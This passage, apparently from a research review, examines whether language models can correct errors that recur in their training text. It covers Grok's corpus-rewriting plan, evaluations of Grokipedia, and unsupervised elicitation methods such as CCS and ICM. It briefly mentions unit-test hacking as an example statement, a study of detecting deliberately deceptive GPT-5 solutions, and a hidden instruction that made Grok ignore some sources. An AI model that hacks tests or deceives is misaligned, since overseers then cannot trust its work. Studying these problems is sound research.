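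Frequency and style don't fully determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what models learned during pretraining and found that, within a stretch of training, they learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might correct biased text better if it learned which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using made-up names for famous people. Each definition, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and definitions with the second tag never did.

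The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions to check them against. It absorbed more of the definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. When asked directly whom a name stood for, however, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

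The model could judge a source's reliability only by its agreement with other training text. It could probably rate sources that repeat one another as reliable, just as truth discovery gave high weights to the related sources.

Models also weigh sources when they read conflicting texts in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 openly available models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

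Developers can help a model learn about sources by labeling each text with its source. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models that saw each document's web address in training needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of models trained on 100 billion without it. This measures learning speed, not truthfulness, but it suggests that models use the labels.

### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

If training doesn't remove shared errors, a developer could try to remove them from the text first. In June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced a plan to do this. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, he wanted Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too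 much garbage".

There is a reasonable case for cleaning training text with a model. The text contains many errors, as the contradictions in Wikipedia show, and no human editors could check trillions of words. A model can compare more documents than any person could, redo calculations and look things up.

A model can be more accurate than the text it learned from. In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, half of the training solutions were wrong, yet the 86-million-parameter model solved 61 percent of new equations, 70 percent of factoring problems and 80 percent of differentiation problems. It solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which were too hard for it. The division of errors among different wrong answers distorts pairwise tests, but it helps here because the model's most probable answer is often correct. If the model rewrote every solution using its most probable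 answer, the text for the first three types of problem would probably become more accurate.

The main objection is that the plan is circular. A model that learned a falsehood from a corpus will tend to treat it as true when editing that corpus, and will "correct" texts that contradict it. A model trained on biology books from 1950 would probably have changed Tjio's accurate count of 46 human chromosomes to 48.

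Krestnikov's figures allow a rough estimate of what repeated rewriting could do. Suppose 60 percent of the solutions in a corpus follow a false rule, and a model trained on it replaces each solution with the answer it prefers. The model prefers the false answer in 72 percent of cases, so that share of the new text is false. Going by the results for corpora that were 70 and 80 percent false, a model trained on the new text would prefer the false answer in about 86 percent of cases. After two rounds, most of the correct solutions would be gone, and the corpus would contradict itself much less. Nobody has run this loop, and the figures come from a very small model. If 60 percent of the solutions were correct at the start, the same process would presumably increase the share of correct ones.

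Wikipedia's editors also learned much of what they know from other texts, so a defender could reply that people are in a similar position. But editors can consult archives and argue with people who learned from different texts, and a model can do something similar if it has access to outside evidence. The objection is therefore weaker against a model that checks each change against a census or a scanned birth record than against one that relies on its own judgment.

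Musk did seek some outside input by inviting users of X to post "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". But people who answer such a request are likely to send claims that lean one way, so their suggestions could add a bias instead of correcting one.

The owner's influence is also a concern. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorized and reversed it. Users can sometimes discover such an instruction, but they would find it much harder to notice sources missing from a rewritten corpus.

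### What evaluations of Grokipedia found

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Outsiders can therefore compare a model's revisions with the original articles, whether or not xAI has retrained Grok on rewritten text.

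At launch, much of Grokipedia's text differed little from Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) collected nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles then available and found that 56 percent carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. An article without the notice, about an Indian power station, still repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

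They also compared the sources that the two encyclopedias cite, using ratings by Wikipedia's editors:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

(Most citations are to sources that the editors haven't rated.) Judging Grokipedia only by Wikipedia's standards would be circular, because Grokipedia was meant to correct Wikipedia. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations going to higher-quality websites, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

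The evidence on whether Grokipedia uses academic sources more than Wikipedia does is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic sources make up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, both in heavily edited articles and in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026. The studies covered different articles, and only the first limited its count to the most-cited websites.

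Good sources don't guarantee accurate articles, and direct checks of accuracy are scarce. Adair, a journalism professor, checked Grokipedia's article about himself and found 32 errors. Seven seemed to be invented, such as an award he never won. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors, though at 700 words it was only an eighth as long. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Programs that search Wikipedia for contradictions also confuse people who share a name.

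Adair's test is strong in one respect, because he knew the facts from his own life. But it covers only one person, and he also credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacks. Estimating Grokipedia's overall accuracy would require checking a random sample of its claims against evidence from outside both encyclopedias.

Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal, so several studies have looked at political slant. An earlier comparison, summarized in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings but that Grokipedia was modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. A change in slant doesn't by itself show whether the articles became more or less accurate.

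Grokipedia's correction system was also partly circular. Readers could suggest changes, but Grok reviewed them, as ThePrint explains. According to PPC Land, two automated accounts named after Grok made 57.8 percent of the edit requests that researchers examined. The same model could therefore write an article, propose a change to it and approve that change.

The system then stopped reviewing edits around April 24, 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Several readers pointed out that the article on SpaceX didn't mention the company's stock market launch on June 12, but their suggestions stayed in the queue. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. The omission shows that a model-written reference work can fall behind the facts even when people supply the right information, though it wasn't a failure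 of Grok's judgment.

### Experiments with rewritten training text

Developers already use models to filter and rewrite training text, but usually to improve the writing rather than the facts. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), a second model checks each rewritten passage. Its instructions require the rewriting to preserve the original meaning, so a clearly written false claim should normally survive.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports a controlled test of how rewriting training text affects a model's accuracy. It compares models trained only on filtered web text with models trained on a mix of such text and passages rewritten by a model. The tests covered general knowledge and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

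| Model size and test | Filtered web text | With rewritten text added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 18.5% | 21.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, general knowledge | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, general knowledge | 51.3% | 54.3% |

All four scores rose by 2 to 3 points, so text written by a model doesn't necessarily make the next model less truthful. But the researchers added rewritten text without removing the rest, which differs from Musk's plan. The improvement could have come from clearer writing, greater variety or knowledge that the rewriting model contributed. The scores don't show how many false claims the rewriting removed or introduced.

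Deleting every falsehood might also have a drawback. When Ravfogel and his coauthors trained all parts of their simple network on only true examples, it never learned to separate true from false, but it did learn to when one example in a thousand was false. A real model might likewise need to see some false claims to recognize others. Developers could keep disputed passages and label them with their source and the evidence against them, though it is unclear how well models would learn from such labels.

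Researchers don't yet seem to have published an experiment in which a model corrects the facts in a large corpus and they compare new models trained on the original and corrected versions. A small version would be feasible. Researchers could plant scattered mistakes and one consistent falsehood in a corpus, then have a model trained on that corpus rewrite it. A second model with access to outside records could rewrite another copy. Krestnikov's results suggest that the first model would remove many of the scattered mistakes but leave the consistent falsehood in place, or spread it further if it was already the majority claim.

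## Using consistency in place of labels

Developers often train a model to answer correctly using examples that people have labeled. If people don't know the right answers, or share a mistaken belief about them, the model learns their errors. Some methods therefore don't use human labels. They assume that a model has already learned much of what is true from its training text, and they use consistency to find it.

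### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a probe on a model's activations without any labels:

1. A program writes each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
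2. It records the model's activations for both versions. From each "yes" version it subtracts the average of all the "yes" versions, and it does the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
3. The probe turns the activations into two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that the "yes" and "no" versions are true. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

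The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss is zero whether the probe assigns 1 and 0 to a pair of opposite answers or 0 and 1. The probe therefore sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and his coauthors treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the right answers.

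Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to favor neither option overall, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, the researchers began each prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggested that a probe might recover the truth even when a model's output was false.

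### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Each probability is 0 or 1 and the two always add up to 1, so the loss is zero, but the answers have nothing to do with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about statements that are "true and widely believed".

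A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any such probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. This is because swapping p₊ and p₋ for some of the questions reverses those answers but leaves the loss unchanged.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would produce them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues used movie reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, with 100 percent accuracy.

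In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In another test, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers for those texts, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

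The consistency rule also seems to have contributed little to CCS's original success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, doesn't use the rule, yet it scored 70.1 percent in the experiments by Burns's team, about a point below CCS. Farquhar's team also found that the two methods gave similar answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem even if they used more rules. To predict text, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent too.

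### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome this problem by requiring more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The model then learns from those labels. The score for a set of labels is

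score = α × Σ ln P(label | all the other labeled examples) − number of inconsistencies,

where α sets how much predictability counts. To obtain each P, the model reads the other examples and their labels in its prompt.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
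4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labelings. The table compares three of those four with a labeling in which every statement is true. The probabilities are made up, and α is 1. The score counts each clashing pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Predictability | Inconsistencies | Score |
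|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

Labeling everything true makes the labels easiest to predict, but the penalty rules it out. The third labeling is consistent but follows no single idea of harmlessness. The second follows a single idea, but it is the opposite of what the model learned "harmless" to mean. That leaves the first labeling, and consistency alone would not have been enough to select it.

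With thousands of examples, a program can't try every labeling. ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example, labeled or not, and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If two labels now conflict, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

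Accepting some worse labelings early helps the search recover from a bad start. In one test that started with every label wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. These were checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on labels from different sources, and the accuracy of a CCS probe:

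| Task | CCS probe | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The reference labels were individual human annotators' judgments for Alpaca and the correct answers for the other tasks. ICM beat the human labels on Alpaca and came close to the correct answers on three tasks.

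The blog task shows that consistency can reveal little about the accuracy of human labels. Five people judged pairs of posts, each with one post by a man and one by a woman. Their labels always followed the rule that only one post in a pair could be the man's, but they were right only 60 percent of the time on the test pairs. ICM's labels had to follow the same rule and led to about 80 percent accuracy. Both sets of labels would have received a perfect score on a consistency check, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned about men's and women's writing.

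ICM can also settle on the wrong concept. The researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model which poem was better without telling it this rule, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guessing. The model judged the poems by other criteria, and making its labels consistent with one another could not reveal the researchers' unstated preference.

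The team also used ICM to train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies, and then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code, where the human labels were probably more accurate. The scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers.

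### What simpler techniques achieve

Much of ICM's success may come from simpler techniques. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested several of them separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They measured how much each one narrowed the gap between a model's accuracy without examples or training and its accuracy with correct labels:

| Technique | Gap closed by putting examples in the prompt | Gap closed by training |
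|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated prompting with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Examples with random labels help because they show the model what the task is and how to write its answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy within 1 percentage point of the accuracy with correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K, the gap was larger, with accuracy reaching about 61 percent with random labels and 68 percent with correct ones.

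In repeated prompting, or bootstrapping, the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. On GSM8K, bootstrapping took at least two rounds to make much difference. Choosing only the model's most confident answers as examples added little after several rounds.

To enforce consistency, the researchers kept the answer the model was most confident in and marked the conflicting ones false. This is a simple version of the choice a MaxSAT solver makes. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the model's first answers after this step worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

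These results depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the unsupervised methods only bring out what it had already learned. They didn't test ICM itself on the larger sets.

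### A consistency rule that contained the answers

ICM's high score on TruthfulQA is partly suspect because the correct labels leaked into the consistency rule. Wen's paper describes the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues report that the program instead grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels, then required all the true answers to share one label and all the false ones to share the opposite label.

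For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, the suggested answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were in the same group. A model can reject London if it has learned that London is a capital, and the rule then rejects the other three, including Saint Petersburg, which the model might otherwise have accepted. An ordinary consistency rule can't do this, because rejecting one answer doesn't show that a different answer is false.

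The team had other doubts about the original results. They measured about 75 percent accuracy on the blog task without any examples, while Wen's team had reported about 65. This left less room for ICM to improve accuracy. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may have lowered some scores.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent. Without correct labels, someone running the search wouldn't know when to stop. However, a member of Wen's team had reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

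### When something else is more prominent than truth

All of these tests were easy in that no other feature was more prominent to the model than the one the researchers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the tests harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, along with CCS, PCA and several other methods.

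In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. The researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The character's agreement was probably more prominent to the model than the other changes.

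Another experiment used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about which statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions combined many PCA probes. Even a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, mostly tracked political leaning.

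The result was similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

Another test mixed math solutions with political opinions. The methods were about equally confident about both, when they should have been confident about the math and unsure about the opinions. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's own summary, adds that bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels fit together well because they all follow one political outlook.

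Researchers have tried to make probes less sensitive to such features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting activations into groups and normalizing each group separately. Canavan's team tried this on some of their tests, and it didn't change their main conclusions. Combining many probes helped only in some cases.

Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures could go unnoticed. The methods are most useful when nobody has correct labels, but without those labels nobody can measure how accurate the methods are. Someone who tested a method only on ordinary math problems would see it score well and might then trust it with political claims.

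### Does pretraining anchor the search?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work and a reply to the worry that they will find any consistent falsehood. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + …,

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM's score is similar, except that it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

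In their example, 30 percent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35 percent, but only 17.5 percent of people choose both. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise twice, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Coherence here measures the probability the model assigns to the answers occurring together, so how well it tracks the truth depends on what the model has learned.

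The coherence of a set of answers, with the minus sign removed, is also about the number of bits needed to write the answers down in an efficient code based on the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee. Suppose a method has N correctly labeled examples and picks the answers that best combine accuracy on those examples with a short code. If the true answers take B bits, then with probability 1 − δ

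accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

With 10,000 labeled examples and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an accuracy of about 80 percent if the true answers take 100 bits. If they take 1,000 bits, because the model assigns them a low probability, the guarantee drops to 37 percent.

Another theorem shows that the guarantee is strongest when the probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers, which supports taking them from a pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues point out that a good worst-case guarantee doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they haven't compared the method directly with its rivals. The theorems also assume some labeled examples, and the claim that maximizing coherence alone achieves the same result is only a conjecture.

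Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the search unlikely to settle on an internally consistent conspiracy theory. The pretraining data includes a vast amount of text that contradicts most conspiracy theories, so these theories would get low scores. The researchers expect models that reason better to detect more hidden conflicts. They also say that people usually abandoned false ideologies, such as the moral defense of slavery, because those ideologies clashed with new observations.

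This reply works well for falsehoods that most of the training text contradicts. It is much weaker for errors that the text repeats, because a model assigns them high probability and can encode them in few bits. In experiments with small models, correct answers had no advantage over a single consistent false rule that was equally common. New observations from outside the model can expose such an error, but searching the model's existing answers doesn't provide any.

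The LIAR results raise a different problem. Canavan's team used pretrained models, which already had the anchor, but most methods still sorted the statements by politics. A pretrained model has learned many ways to classify statements, and it has learned political leaning well. Qiu and colleagues concede that pretraining and reasoning may not be enough to single out one correct set of answers.

Their own experiments do offer some support for coherence. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard math problems and for deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read each solution alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers took groups of about five solutions to related problems and measured how much the solutions in each group helped predict one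 another. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so errors that a model makes sincerely might be harder to detect.

They also had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 math problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent on those problems and from about 30 to 40 percent on separate ones. Some early runs got stuck on similar, poor answers. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in answers from the original model.

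### Labels for what different groups value

Pretraining also captures some people's values better than others'. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one party, would answer survey questions. A label was correct if it matched the group's most common answer. Llama 3.1 70B then used these labeled examples to predict the group's answers to other questions. On a survey covering many countries, it was right 71.7 percent of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2 percent with correct ones. On a survey of Americans, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent.

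The researchers then changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping the number of errors the same but making the labels less coherent. The model's accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. This is some of the best evidence that coherence matters beyond the accuracy of individual labels. A likely reason is that labels reflecting one outlook help the model recognize the group, while scattered errors hide the pattern. The result doesn't show that coherent labels are more likely to be correct, since both sets of labels were equally accurate.

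The benefit varied between groups. Examples labeled by ICM didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. One small model, OLMo 3 7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of four tests. For groups that the training text covers poorly, the researchers recommend asking people the questions on which the model is least certain. This improved predictions more than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

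### Training a model to agree with itself

A related method has the model answer each question many times, uses the most common answer in place of a correct label, and rewards the answers that match it. In *Better, Faster* (2026), training this way improved several Qwen 2.5 models by an average of 6.14 percent, slightly less than training on correct answers did.

Training on a model's own votes can work even though a vote only repeats what the model already tends to say. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explains this by looking at how training on one question affects the others. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1 percent of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from that question's own label. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction. In the five models Wilson measured, the errors were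 as scattered as those from random rewards, and each training step moved the model in nearly the same direction as correct labels would have. Models trained on correct labels still performed better.

The distinction between random and systematic error also applies to errors in the training signal. Wrong majority answers don't cancel out if many of them err in the same direction. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes how rewards for agreement can drive a model toward giving the same answer to every question. It proposes training only on the reasoning and leaving out the final answer.

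A wrong majority can also reinforce itself. GRPO, a common training method, adjusts each reward using the average and spread of the rewards for the same question. If a share v of the answers match the majority, each of them gets an adjusted reward of √((1 − v)/v) and each of the others gets −√(v/(1 − v)). These are 0.33 and −3 when 90 percent of the answers match, and about 0.1 and −10 when 99 percent do. If the majority is wrong, a rare correct answer gets a large penalty. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that these penalties grow without limit as agreement approaches 100 percent.

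*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where this seems to have happened. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. Almost all of those answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero.

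Such failures are most likely on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Its remedy is to give more weight to answers that an outside tool has verified. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer and uses a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. Both remedies still use the vote to find likely answers, but they also need outside evidence, which is easier to get for mathematics than for history or politics.
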